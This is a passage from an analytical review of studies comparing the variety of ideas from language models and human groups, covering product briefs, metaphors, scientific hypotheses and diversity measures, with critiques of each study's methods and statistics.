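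The researchers also split all 400 ideas at the median for novelty and for purchase intent. The students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas above the median on both. GPT-4 had more ideas that were above the median only for purchase intent (74 against 30), while the students had more that were above it only for novelty (69 against 34). By this rough measure, a firm looking for ideas that were both new and wanted would have found equal numbers in the two pools.

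The widest gap in the table is in similarity. GPT-4's ideas were nearly twice as similar to one another as the students' were, and most of that gap remained when the researchers reworded every idea in the same style. The six examples improved quality and slightly reduced variety, as one would expect if examples pull a model towards what they have in common. Terwiesch and colleagues worry about the products that a narrow search misses, and ratings of single ideas can't show how much those products would have been worth.

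### The same gap in other people's data

One class of MBA students could be unusually varied, so Terwiesch and colleagues applied the same measure to data from three other research groups. One of these groups, Boussioux and colleagues, had run two tasks, so counting the MBA data there were five datasets from four studies.

| Data | Task | Similarity, people | Similarity, model |
|---|---|---|---|
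| Terwiesch and colleagues | Products for students | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 (GPT-4) |
| Boussioux and colleagues | Unmet needs in a circular economy | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 (GPT-4) |
| Boussioux and colleagues | Solutions to those needs | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 (GPT-4) |
| Hubert and colleagues | Consequences of imagined events | 0.112 | 0.270 (GPT-4) |
| Stevenson and colleagues | New uses for everyday objects | 0.172 | 0.190 (GPT-3) |

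The model's ideas were more alike than people's in all 16 comparisons. The result was the same every time on two other measures, similarity to the centre and the average length of the links in the shortest network that connects all the ideas in a pool. Combining the five datasets, the researchers estimate that a model's ideas are 0.090 more similar than people's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.038 to 0.142.

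These comparisons are strong evidence that people's ideas vary more than the models' ideas, but weak evidence of how much more. Twelve of the 16 comparisons come from Boussioux and colleagues, who had 54 human ideas per task and 30 from GPT-4 in each condition, so the 16 results are far from independent. The gap ranges from 0.018 in the task with everyday objects to 0.388 in one of the circular-economy conditions. Terwiesch and colleagues attribute this range to the task, because open-ended problems leave people more room to vary their ideas. That is plausible, but the oldest model has the smallest gap, so the data can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Every model in the table came from OpenAI.

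### What narrows the gap

The rest of the study tests remedies. For most methods the researchers generated 2,000 ideas, drew 100 at random, and scored their diversity (1 minus mean pairwise similarity). Every remedy ran on GPT-4o except the one that pooled models from four companies.

| Pool of 100 ideas | Diversity | Change from plain GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 | |
| Four companies' models pooled | 0.763 | |
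| Random personas | 0.757 | +0.078 |
| Problem chosen by a person, solution by the model | 0.739 | +0.060 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 | +0.056 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.698 | +0.019 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 | 0 |
| Each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 | −0.104 |
| One idea per separate session | 0.452 | −0.227 |

The best pool mixed 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Meincke said in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* that a team should try several chatbots because ideas from a single chatbot "all come from the same underlying distribution".

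The published scores allow a rough calculation of how well this works. A pool of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. With 25 ideas per model, both ideas come from the same model in 1,200 of those pairs and from different models in the other 3,750. On their own, the four models had an average diversity of 0.736. For the mixed pool to reach 0.763, the pairs that cross from one model to another must average

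$$\frac{4950 \times 0.763 - 1200 \times 0.736}{3750} \approx 0.772$$

which is almost exactly the students' score. On this measure, then, two ideas from different companies' models are about as unlike as two ideas from the class, and the pool falls short because about a quarter of its pairs come from a single model. More models would shrink that quarter. If they behaved like these four, though, the pool would level off at about 0.77, level with the students and no higher. The calculation also sits awkwardly with Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models arrive at similar answers. Perhaps a product brief leaves models more room to differ than the questions in that study did.

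The best of the four models scored 0.756 alone, so pooling added only 0.007. But firms don't know beforehand which model will score best, and the weakest model in the wider comparison scored 0.495. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore recommend pooling as the easy choice for a manager in doubt.

For the persona test, they wrote 100 descriptions of students, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and gave a different one to each of 20 sessions. In another test, each session had to respect a design constraint, such as making the product fold flat to fit in an envelope. The sonnets served as a rough control, since they add new text unrelated to products. They barely helped, so the variation probably has to relate to the task, either by suggesting different needs or by ruling out the obvious products.

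In the human-chosen-problem method, GPT-4o received 100 student ideas and wrote ten other solutions to the problem behind each, and the researchers kept one of the ten at random. Terwiesch and colleagues see a division of labour here, in which people find the needs and the model finds the solutions. But the resulting pool scored 0.739 for diversity, against 0.773 for the students' ideas, even though both addressed the same problems. The model therefore seems to narrow the range when it chooses solutions, even if uniform wording accounts for part of the gap. The method also needs people to supply a hundred different problems first, which is a good share of the work.

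Chain-of-thought prompting came within 0.012 of the students in 2024, but in 2026 it surprisingly closed only a fifth of the gap between plain GPT-4o and people. The 2026 test used a different model and a prompt that asked for ten ideas per step instead of 100 titles at once.

The researchers also built the pools differently. In 2024 the 100 ideas in a pool all came from one session. In 2026 they were a random draw from 2,000, and if those came from 20 sessions of 100, as they did for the personas, only about one pair of ideas in 20 came from the same session. The 2024 score therefore measured diversity within a session, and the 2026 score almost entirely measured diversity between sessions. Chain-of-thought prompting did well on the 2024 score and poorly on the 2026 score, while personas did well on the 2026 score. Deng and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, and the agreement is more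 persuasive because Terwiesch and colleagues did not set out to test the theory.

### Two methods that backfire

Terwiesch and colleagues expected the "bolder" method to work, since brainstorming guides have for decades told people to go for wild ideas. They gave GPT-4o 100 ideas, told it to make each one bolder, and then repeated this with the results. Many of the ideas ended up with similar features, especially scents.

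This probably happened because the model revised each idea without regard to the rest. Suppose the pool contains a desk lamp, a laundry bag and a water bottle, and the model is asked separately to make each one bolder. If its most probable way to make a product bolder is to add a scent, all three end up scented. Each may be more unusual than before, but the pool is less varied. The chain-of-thought prompt also asks for bolder ideas, but it asks for them to be more different from each other too, and the model can see the whole list as it revises. Terwiesch and colleagues compare the failure to a climber who keeps going uphill from where he stands and gets stuck on a minor peak.

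Generating one idea per session did worse still, partly because the model has no access in a new session to the ideas from the others. The pool also contains only first ideas, which are the ones the model is most likely to produce. Meincke and colleagues noticed that the most common ideas tend to come early in a reply, so someone who asks for a long list might do well to skip the first few.

The same effect is smaller in the circular-economy data. When a person stayed in one conversation with GPT-4 and kept asking for something different, the unmet needs it proposed had a similarity of 0.465, compared with 0.582 when they came from independent runs of the same prompt.

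### How much "not significantly different" can bear

Terwiesch and colleagues write that the pool of four models "was as good as humans". Their evidence is a difference of 0.010 in the students' favour, with a 95 per cent interval from a student lead of 0.022 to a model lead of 0.002, and a p-value of 0.092. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two pools are equal, because a small sample or a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

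The interval is more informative than the p-value. It rules out a shortfall anywhere near the original GPT-4's 0.188, so the pool of models has closed at least 88 per cent of that gap. The pool could be level with the students or slightly behind, but the interval gives almost no support for it being ahead. To argue for equality, a researcher would have to set a margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter, and show that the true difference is smaller. The four-model pool would just about pass with a margin of 0.02 and fail with 0.01. Nobody has shown how much a difference of 0.01 in embedding similarity matters to a firm, so either margin would be a guess.

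The difference between pooling, which "matched" people, and random personas, which fell significantly short at 0.757, also deserves little weight. The two scores are 0.006 apart, and they vary by more than that depending on which ideas happen to be chosen. The persona method trails the students by 0.016 in the main comparison and by 0.029 in an appendix that scores the same set of personas again. The human benchmark varies too, from 0.779 for all 200 student ideas to 0.773 for the 100 in the table of remedies and 0.757 for ideas from the same collection that Meincke and colleagues scored in 2024. Against that last figure, the personas would tie with people, and the pool of four models would be slightly ahead.

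The interval is probably too narrow. The test treats the 100 ideas in each pool as independent observations, but an idea's score is its average similarity to all the others, so every pair of ideas counts towards two scores. The researchers also compared only one draw of 100 from the 8,000 ideas that the four models had written. They could redraw it a thousand times without generating new ideas and report the spread. The uncertainty on the human side is harder to estimate, because all 50 people came from one course, and more ideas from the same class wouldn't show how a different class would do.

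The study supports the conclusion that the better remedies bring models within a few hundredths of one class of MBA students on one product brief. It cannot show whether the models are just behind the students or level with them.

### The combination that the study left out

Terwiesch and colleagues tested personas and chain-of-thought prompting only separately. Their conclusion that models approach human variety without passing it therefore doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, whose claim is about the two methods combined. Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. In both, personas alone brought GPT-4o to about the human level, while chain-of-thought prompting alone helped but left it clearly below that level.

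Personas raised GPT-4o's diversity score by 0.078, and chain-of-thought prompting raised it by 0.019. If these gains added up, using both, which was not tested, would score 0.776, against 0.773 for people. Gains from two methods need not add up, but they nearly did in Deng and colleagues' category counts. Chain-of-thought prompting added 67 combinations to the default pool of 85, and personas added 105. Together these gains would make 257, and the combined prompts reached 240.

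So even a favourable extrapolation from the Wharton data gives a tie, whereas Deng and colleagues found a lead of 22 per cent. The two teams used different products, people and measures. The Wharton personas were all students, a narrower set than Deng and colleagues' personas, which included retired politicians and ink chemists. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to run the combined prompts on the $50 student brief and score the ideas with both measures.

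## The view that models cannot reproduce the variety of real groups

The 50 MBA students in the Wharton comparisons all took the same course, and a group with more varied backgrounds might be harder to match. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) deliberately recruited such a group and had models imitate each member. The imitations fell well short of the real group. Dong and Yakura call the failure "a structural constraint" and doubt that better prompting would remove it.

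Dong and Yakura start from research on teams, in which mixed groups tend to produce more novel work, and their explanation is close to what Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. They used native language to distinguish people because languages have different stock comparisons, which shape how their speakers reason. They chose metaphors as the task because these differences should show up most clearly there.

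### Metaphors from 644 writers

The study used 644 writers recruited through Prolific in March 2026. Of these, 318 were native English speakers and 326 had another first language, with 34 languages among them. Each person wrote four metaphors in English, describing the most boring class they had sat through, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or show they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in. Every answer had the form "It feels like ... This is because ...".

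Some writers had no AI. Others first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could copy, adapt or ignore. The rest had to think of their own metaphor before GPT-4o offered five ways to explain it. Dong and Yakura registered the design and main measures in advance, which left them less freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Their survey also ended 65 sessions because the writer had switched browser tabs twice.

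To score each pool, they embedded the metaphors without their explanations and used similarity to the centre, so a lower number means more variety.

| Similarity to the centre | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Both groups' metaphors became more alike when GPT-4o supplied the ideas. When it helped only with the explanation, the small difference in scores from the AI-free pools was not statistically significant. So the loss of variety came from using GPT-4o's ideas, not from using AI in itself.

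Polishing did make the wording less varied. When Dong and Yakura embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, the polished pools were less varied than the AI-free ones. The difference was at least as large as for the pools with AI ideas. The writers kept their own comparisons but explained them in a common style.

Without AI, non-native writers produced a more varied pool than native writers, as the theory predicts. Their advantage was 0.024, and it shrank to 0.006 when AI supplied the ideas. Chance could easily produce a change of that size (p = 0.284), so Dong and Yakura's claim that AI ideas "erased" the advantage is too strong.

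In the two AI conditions, non-native writers could talk to GPT-4o in their own language and have it translate the result, and 84 of the 228 did so. Similarity was 0.421 for them, 0.427 for non-native writers who used English and 0.442 for native writers. Dong and Yakura therefore recommend that people think in their own language and translate late. This is easy to try, but the writers chose which language to use, so those who used their own may have differed in other ways. The gap between the two non-native groups is also only 0.006.

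The appendix's polishing prompt for non-native writers tells GPT-4o to suggest complete metaphors, just as in the condition where AI supplied ideas. This is probably a copying error, since those writers' pool stayed close to the AI-free one. If the experiment did use that prompt, the non-native figure for polishing does not measure the effect of polishing.

### Who gains from the ideas

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Without AI, non-native writers' metaphors scored about as well as native writers', so their greater variety did not come from weaker or less coherent work.

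AI ideas raised native writers' scores for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points, and both groups' scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points. The weakest metaphors improved most. Native writers' novelty ratings rose by 7.5 points in the bottom tenth and 4.5 points in the top tenth. Non-native writers showed no clear gain in novelty overall, and novelty improved only in the lowest fifth of their ratings. Someone who needs one outstanding metaphor from the pool, as in the situation Girotra and colleagues describe, benefits less than the average gain suggests.

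Each writer still has a reason to accept the AI's ideas, which again creates a tragedy of the commons. Polishing protects the group's variety but benefits the writer less. It raised native writers' ratings by about 3 points and had no clear effect on the ratings of non-native writers, who add the most variety.

### Replacing the writers with personas

To test whether a model could supply the same variety by playing these 644 people, Dong and Yakura turned each writer's background questionnaire into a persona prompt, including those of the writers who had used AI. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, household income, self-rated social standing, political orientation and experience with AI. One sample prompt describes a 31-year-old White man with a graduate degree, an income of $30,000 to $39,999 and weekly use of AI tools, and requests a single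 novel and surprising metaphor, free of clichés, in the same format that the people used.

Three models played all the personas: GPT-4o mini (a smaller version of GPT-4o), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen3.5-27b, which Dong and Yakura included because its training data contain more languages. In the main comparison, every model wrote in English at a temperature of 1.0. Each model's pool was less varied than any of the three human pools, including the one in which GPT-4o had supplied the ideas.

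The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of the AI-free human pool. That figure is the ratio of the two diversity scores, with diversity as 1 minus similarity:

$$\frac{1 - 0.555}{1 - 0.41} \approx 0.75$$

The same calculation puts the other pools on one scale. The values below are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

| Pool | Similarity to the centre | Diversity relative to people without AI |
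|---|---|---|
| People, no AI | 0.41 | 100% |
| People, AI polishes their ideas | 0.42 | 99% |
| People, AI supplies ideas | 0.45 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.56 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27b, English | 0.56 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, English | 0.69 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, native languages | 0.53 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini, native languages | 0.61 | 67% |
| Plateau reached by raising temperature | 0.50 | 85% |

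People who were shown five of GPT-4o's metaphors still produced a far more varied pool than any model alone. They adapted or ignored enough of the suggestions, or added enough metaphors of their own, to keep most of the variety.

The percentages depend on the diversity score. By the square-root rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach about 83 per cent of human diversity on mean pairwise similarity, the measure that Terwiesch and colleagues used. The pools would still rank in the same order.

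Dong and Yakura then tried two more ways to make the models' metaphors more varied. Since non-native writers had seemed to benefit from their own languages, the personas of writers who had worked in another language now wrote in it too and translated the result into English. This made the metaphors from all three models more varied, with the largest gain for GPT-4o mini. The gain came from those personas, while the native English personas' metaphors were no more varied than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.528, compared with 0.457 for people whose ideas came from AI.

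Finally, the researchers varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 for two of the models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it does not accept values above 1.0. Variety rose until similarity levelled off at about 0.50, which was still 0.04 higher than in the least varied human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 produced more variety than this, but about one word in seven (14.3 per cent) was gibberish, and fewer than three quarters of its answers kept to the required format.

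Dong and Yakura also computed each pool's perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, to see how variety and readability trade off. Perplexity is high when the words in a text are improbable given the words before them, as in garbled text. No model setting matched the human pools' combination of high variety and low perplexity. The models became more varied only by becoming less fluent, as in the Wharton temperature tests.

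### What the simulation left out

Dong and Yakura did not preregister the simulations and present them as exploratory. This matters less because the gaps are large, they are in the same direction for all three models, and the researchers' choices mostly favoured the models. The bigger problem is that they left some approaches untested.

They did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which, combined with personas, made GPT-4o's ideas more diverse than people's in Deng and colleagues' study. Each request asked for one metaphor, so every simulated pool consists of first answers, like the Wharton pool with one idea per session. The comparison is fair, since the people also gave only one metaphor per topic. Chain-of-thought prompting might not have helped with only one metaphor per request, because in Deng and colleagues' study it hardly changed a session's first idea. A proper test would ask every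 person and every persona for ten metaphors on each topic, or have each persona draft a list and submit one item at random.

Dong and Yakura also did not report a pool that mixes the three models, although pooling was the best remedy in the Wharton tests. They argue that because each model fell short separately, spreading users across providers doesn't restore variety. That doesn't follow, because three pools that each lack variety can form a varied one if they contain different ideas. The experiment already produced the data needed to check this.

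The personas were less detailed than Deng and colleagues', giving demographic facts rather than interests and occupations, which may be part of why they had less effect. The political orientation field was nearly useless, because the sample prompt gives the man's orientation as "1 on the survey's scale" without explaining which end of the scale is 1.

The topics also favour people. Everyone who answers "the most disgusting thing you ever ate" remembers a different meal and bases the metaphor on it. The model has no such memory, and giving it a persona's income and education doesn't supply one. A brief for a fitness product gives everyone the same starting point, so people's advantage should be smaller there. This could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, and it would support Dong and Yakura for work that draws on personal experience. One could test it by having the model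 invent each persona's meal, classroom and messy room before writing the metaphor.

Finally, the panel rated only the metaphors people wrote, so readers might have preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6's, as buyers preferred GPT-4's products to the students'. Models can't replace the panel, because when Dong and Yakura had three models rank the human metaphors, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with the panel's (0.31 to 0.38).

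The experiment is strong evidence that demographic personas, native languages and high temperatures do not make these three models as varied as this group of writers. It is only weak evidence that the limit is built into the models, because similarity fell from 0.56 to about 0.50 as the researchers tried more methods, and they did not try the two that had worked best elsewhere.

### Scientific hypotheses

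In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied research ideas, which are longer and less personal than metaphors. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the background and the open question from each preprint, leaving out what its authors had proposed. Then 26 models each suggested as many hypotheses as the preprint's authors had. The researchers invited the preprints' authors to judge five of the suggestions for their own paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

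Bao and colleagues measured variety without using those ratings. They embedded every hypothesis, treated it as a step away from the question it answered, and measured how widely each source's steps spread. Ordinary chat models produced hypotheses similar to one another's and covered a narrow range. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread much further, 0.15 against 0.09 on one version of the measure. Their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors.

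This counts against a general claim that models cannot match the variety of real groups, though it is not quite a test of that claim. Bao and colleagues compared one model's answers to many different questions with many authors' answers to those questions. If they had instead given a single question to a hundred sessions of the model and a hundred scientists, the sessions might well have converged. They also reduced the embeddings from 768 dimensions to two or three before measuring the spread, which discards a lot of detail, although several reduction methods gave the same result.

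Even where the models' ideas were as spread out as people's, they included almost no null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect or relationship is absent. In a check on 10,000 journal articles from 2026, the articles' own hypotheses included one in about 1.0 per cent of cases, and no model went above 0.35 per cent. Giving the models fuller background text and web search did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues blame the published record, since scientists seldom publish failed predictions and models therefore rarely encounter them.

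The scientists rated models' ideas lower in the social sciences than in any other field on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Bao and colleagues suspect that models do worst where experts hold competing theories and there is no consensus to imitate. Groups of real experts should also disagree most in those fields. But social scientists may be stricter raters, and all the participants knew that the ideas came from AI.

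Bao and colleagues used personas only when models acted as judges. They gave the judging model a scientist's own hypotheses as its point of view and checked whether its ratings moved closer to that scientist's. The gains were small, and no judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35. These results are not evidence against using personas to generate ideas.

The ratings suggest that variety can also be lost when scientists choose which ideas to pursue. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own and ideas that seemed likely to be true, and novelty mattered less to them than likelihood. If they choose this way, their research will be narrow even when the pool of ideas is varied. Bao and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why AI-assisted science seems to be narrowing even though reasoning models produce ideas as varied as people's.

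Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a modest shortfall when they compared ideas from AI research agents with human papers in the same research areas. These agents are systems that use a language model to carry out research tasks by themselves. Their ideas scored 0.554 on the study's measure of breadth, 7.5 per cent below the papers' 0.599. Breadth was 0.572 between ideas from different agent systems and 0.570 between ideas from different underlying models, so mixing sources would recover less than half of the gap. This is less encouraging for pooling than the Wharton result.

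### Bolder prompts and shared habits

The results of Carichon and colleagues show that novelty and variety can diverge. The most effective prompts were short. One told the model to leave the usual categories, another told it to include wild and playful ideas, and a third, a version of brainstorming, asked for bold and even absurd solutions. Elaborate design procedures such as SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to modify an existing product, did little better than a plain request.

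Adding an unexpected adjective to the task made the solutions more novel but less different from one another. Perhaps the adjective gave every idea in the list the same theme, much as the "bolder" instruction in the Wharton study led to one scented product after another.

The solutions were similar across models and leaned heavily towards digital technology. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar finding by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who reported that chatbots match or beat people on individual creativity tasks but give answers very similar to one another's. Both results support Dong and Yakura's suspicion that using several models isn't equivalent to having several people. But Carichon and colleagues had no human pool, so they can't show how far the models fall short of people. Their diversity scores are also hard to compare between models, because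 they measure the distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour in the list, which tends to shrink as the list grows. Grok 4.1 and Llama 3.1 scored almost the same, at 0.482 and 0.485, but Grok wrote about 20 ideas per list and Llama about nine, so Grok probably produced a wider range of ideas.

### Naming unrelated words

Much of the research on human and machine creativity uses a far simpler exercise, the Divergent Association Task. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100, so "cat" and "parliament" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

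Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine*, gave the test to people and models. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 under another title. They found that models were no more creative on average than diverse samples of people, and that people did better at the top end of the scores. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a study with a different average result, co-written by Jay Olson, who developed the test. In that study, models such as GPT-4 beat the average person but trailed highly creative people by a wide margin. Both studies found that people did better at the top end, which matters more than the average to anyone who wants the best idea from a large group.

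But the test is a poor measure of collective diversity because it scores each list separately. A hundred sessions could all name the same ten words and all score well. At most, the test measures diversity within a session, and Deng and colleagues found that a default session already ranged about as widely as one person. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about exceptional individuals, not about whether a group of people has more variety than a group of sessions.

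The test may not measure creativity in models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared a range of leading models with two baselines that involve no creativity. One was a set of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database, and the other was the same models told explicitly to maximise their score on the test. No family of models outscored the random nouns at any temperature, and most families scored higher with the instruction to maximise their score. Nakajima and colleagues used a newer embedding model than the original test because the older one tends to reward rare words. This change does not explain the result, since earlier researchers who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also found that random nouns generally scored higher.

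Random words win because the test scores only how far apart the words are in meaning. To fix this, Nakajima and colleagues give the participant a cue word and ask for nouns that are all related to it but as different from each other as possible. For the cue "unity", one model answered with words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A random list fails this version because its words are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models often did best, while the more advanced model families kept closer to the cue and produced less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training makes models' answers more appropriate but less novel.

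Every comparison of idea pools that relies on embeddings alone has the same flaw, because the embeddings of nonsense are widely spread. GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 shows that a model's diversity score can rise when it writes badly. Dong and Yakura guarded against this by checking for gibberish and fluency, and by using the panel's ratings of the human metaphors.

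## What counts as surpassing a human group

The finding that combined prompting makes models' ideas more diverse than people's rests mainly on one measure, the number of different category combinations in a pool. On some other measures of the same ideas, people do better or the difference is too small to matter. The result also depends on the size of the pools and on which people are chosen for the comparison.

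### A pool can win on count and lose on distance

Suppose two pools each contain four fitness products, and three numbers represent each product's health goal, psychological need and product form. Pool A holds (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (1,1,3) and (1,1,4). These could be a dumbbell set, an app, a wearable and a piece of furniture, all meant to make strength training more convenient. Pool B holds (1,1,1) twice and (2,2,2) twice, perhaps two portable dumbbell sets and two meditation apps for groups of friends.

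| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Different combinations | 4 | 2 |
| Mean distance (0 to 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Single categories covered | 6 | 6 |

In pool A, any two ideas differ only in product form, so every pair has a distance of 1. Pool B has six pairs. Two are identical and the other four differ on everything, so the mean distance is 12/6 = 2. Pool A scores higher on count, pool B scores higher on distance, and they tie on single categories. A firm that already knows its customers want convenient strength training would get more from pool A. A firm with no idea what will sell might prefer pool B, because it contains two unrelated ideas.

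The count gives a combination that appears once the same weight as one that appears fifty times. Mean distance depends on how evenly the ideas are spread, because it is the chance that two random ideas differ in goal, plus the same chance for need and for form. This also means that a large pool can't reach the nominal maximum of 3. If the ideas were spread perfectly evenly over nine goals, nine needs and ten forms, the mean distance would be

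$$\frac{8}{9} + \frac{8}{9} + \frac{9}{10} \approx 2.68$$

The human pool that Deng and colleagues collected scores 2.43, about nine tenths of that, so a model has little room to beat people on distance.

Their data include a weaker version of the toy case. They had two models, GPT-4o and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, sort the ideas into categories. When gemini-2.5-flash sorted the ideas that gemini-3.1-pro-preview had written with the combined prompts, it found 281 combinations, compared with 224 for people. But the mean distances were tied, at 2.434 for the model's ideas and 2.439 for people's. In the other four pairings of a writing model and a sorting model, the combined prompts led on both measures.

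### The same ideas under embedding scores

Deng and colleagues also applied two published embedding scores to their pools. The first is 100 minus the similarity to the centre. The second, the share of unique concepts, is the number of concepts divided by the number of ideas. Any two ideas whose cosine similarity is above 0.80 are linked, and each linked cluster counts as one concept.

| 990 ideas per pool | Centre diversity: GPT-4o | Gemini | gpt-5.6-sol | Unique concepts: GPT-4o | Gemini | gpt-5.6-sol |
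|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 47.8% | 56.1% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary personas | 8.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary personas and chain-of-thought prompting | 10.1 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| People | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

People score higher than every model condition on centre diversity, though only narrowly on Gemini. The combined prompts beat people on unique concepts by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 ideas in 990, but that is the largest lead any pool could have had. The share of unique concepts is useful for detecting a default model that repeats itself, but not for ranking pools that rarely repeat themselves. On the two newer models, ordinary personas alone already beat people on this measure.

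So the main result, a lead of 22 per cent or more on combinations, does not hold on either embedding score. People lead on one, and the two sides nearly tie at the maximum on the other. The ranking of the model conditions changes less between measures. For each model, the default pool is the least varied on both embedding scores, and no other model pool scores higher than the combined one.

### Wording or meaning

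Deng and colleagues prefer the category count because embeddings also capture wording, which they think exaggerates the human lead. Answers that stray from the brief also make a pool look more varied. The two suggestions to eat fruit every day, which Deng and colleagues use as their example, are answers of this kind, because the brief asked for a product.

To see how much the choice of score matters, they drew groups of ten people and of ten default GPT-4o sessions, then divided the gap between the two averages by the spread of the group scores. This standardised gap was 16.4 for centre diversity, between 5.0 and 6.8 for the three category measures, and only 4.6 for the share of unique concepts. Of the two embedding scores, the complaint therefore applies only to centre diversity.

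Even for centre diversity, a large standardised gap does not prove exaggeration. The gap is large partly because scores for default sessions vary little between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on a mean of 7.0. A measure that varies this little can give large standardised gaps even when it is accurate. Deng and colleagues accept that the comparison does not show the true size of the gap.

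Terwiesch and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in the voice of a product listing. They told the model to avoid questions, exclamations and the first person, not to invent features, and to keep each description within five words of its original length. If wording had caused the gap, this rewriting should have closed it.

| Gap in mean pairwise similarity between GPT-4 and students | Original | After rewriting | Also adjusting for word count |
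|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, brief only | 0.193 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4, brief and examples | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.177 |

Between 80 and 90 per cent of the gap remained after the rewriting. A model rewrote the ideas, and it may have made some of the students' odder ones more conventional. That would also have shrunk the gap, so wording could account for less than the 10 to 20 per cent that disappeared.

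This settles the question for the GPT-4 of 2023, which was far behind the students, but not for the better methods, which were much closer. Rewriting narrowed one gap by 0.039 and the other by 0.021. The best methods in the same study trail the students by only 0.010 (the pool of four companies' models) and 0.016 (random personas). If wording favors the students by as much in those comparisons, these methods are level with the students or slightly ahead. This is only a possibility, because nobody has rewritten those pools, and four companies' models probably vary their wording more than one model does.

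The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of people's lead on centre diversity comes from wording. The default models trail people by 3.5 to 4.7 points. If wording accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that gap, it contributes between 0.35 and 0.95 points. Removing that much would erase the 0.3-point shortfall of the combined prompts on Gemini but not the 1.5-point shortfalls on GPT-4o and gpt-5.6-sol. The percentage comes from a study with a different task and embedding model. The online workers may also have phrased their ideas less uniformly than MBA students writing up a course assignment, in which case wording would explain more of the lead. Running the rewriting prompt on the fitness ideas would take little effort and would replace this guesswork with a measurement.

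### How far to trust the categories

Category counts avoid the wording problem but depend on the choice of categories. According to the revised paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first gave the ideas free-form labels (49 for health goals, 106 for needs and 37 for product forms), then condensed these 192 labels into 21 themes. Deng and colleagues revised the themes by hand into the final 28 categories, and GPT-4o sorted every idea into them.

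Their revisions were sensible, but each one changes the counts. For example, they merged "Guidance & Instruction" with "Progress Tracking & Feedback" because a device that corrects a user's form fits both. The default model often proposes devices that track progress, so separate categories might have given it more combinations. The scheme also has no "Other" category, so the sorting model must put a product unlike anything on the list into the closest category, and its novelty isn't counted.

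The count also depends on how fine the categories are. The 192 original labels allow about 192,000 combinations, so nearly every idea would be unique and the count would hit its ceiling, as the share of unique concepts does. With three or four broad categories per dimension, every large pool would cover nearly every combination. The final scheme's 810 combinations lie between these extremes, where pools can differ, but nobody has checked whether the models' lead holds at other levels of detail.

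People already cover all 28 single categories in the scheme, so a model can tie with them on this count but never surpass them. The count also could not include a new kind of goal or product.

Reliability is the other concern. The two sorting models gave the same label 76.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

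where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Here kappa is 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 22 per cent. Researchers usually call 0.70 substantial. Agreement was highest for product form (0.75) and lowest for psychological need (0.64), which is often a matter of interpretation.

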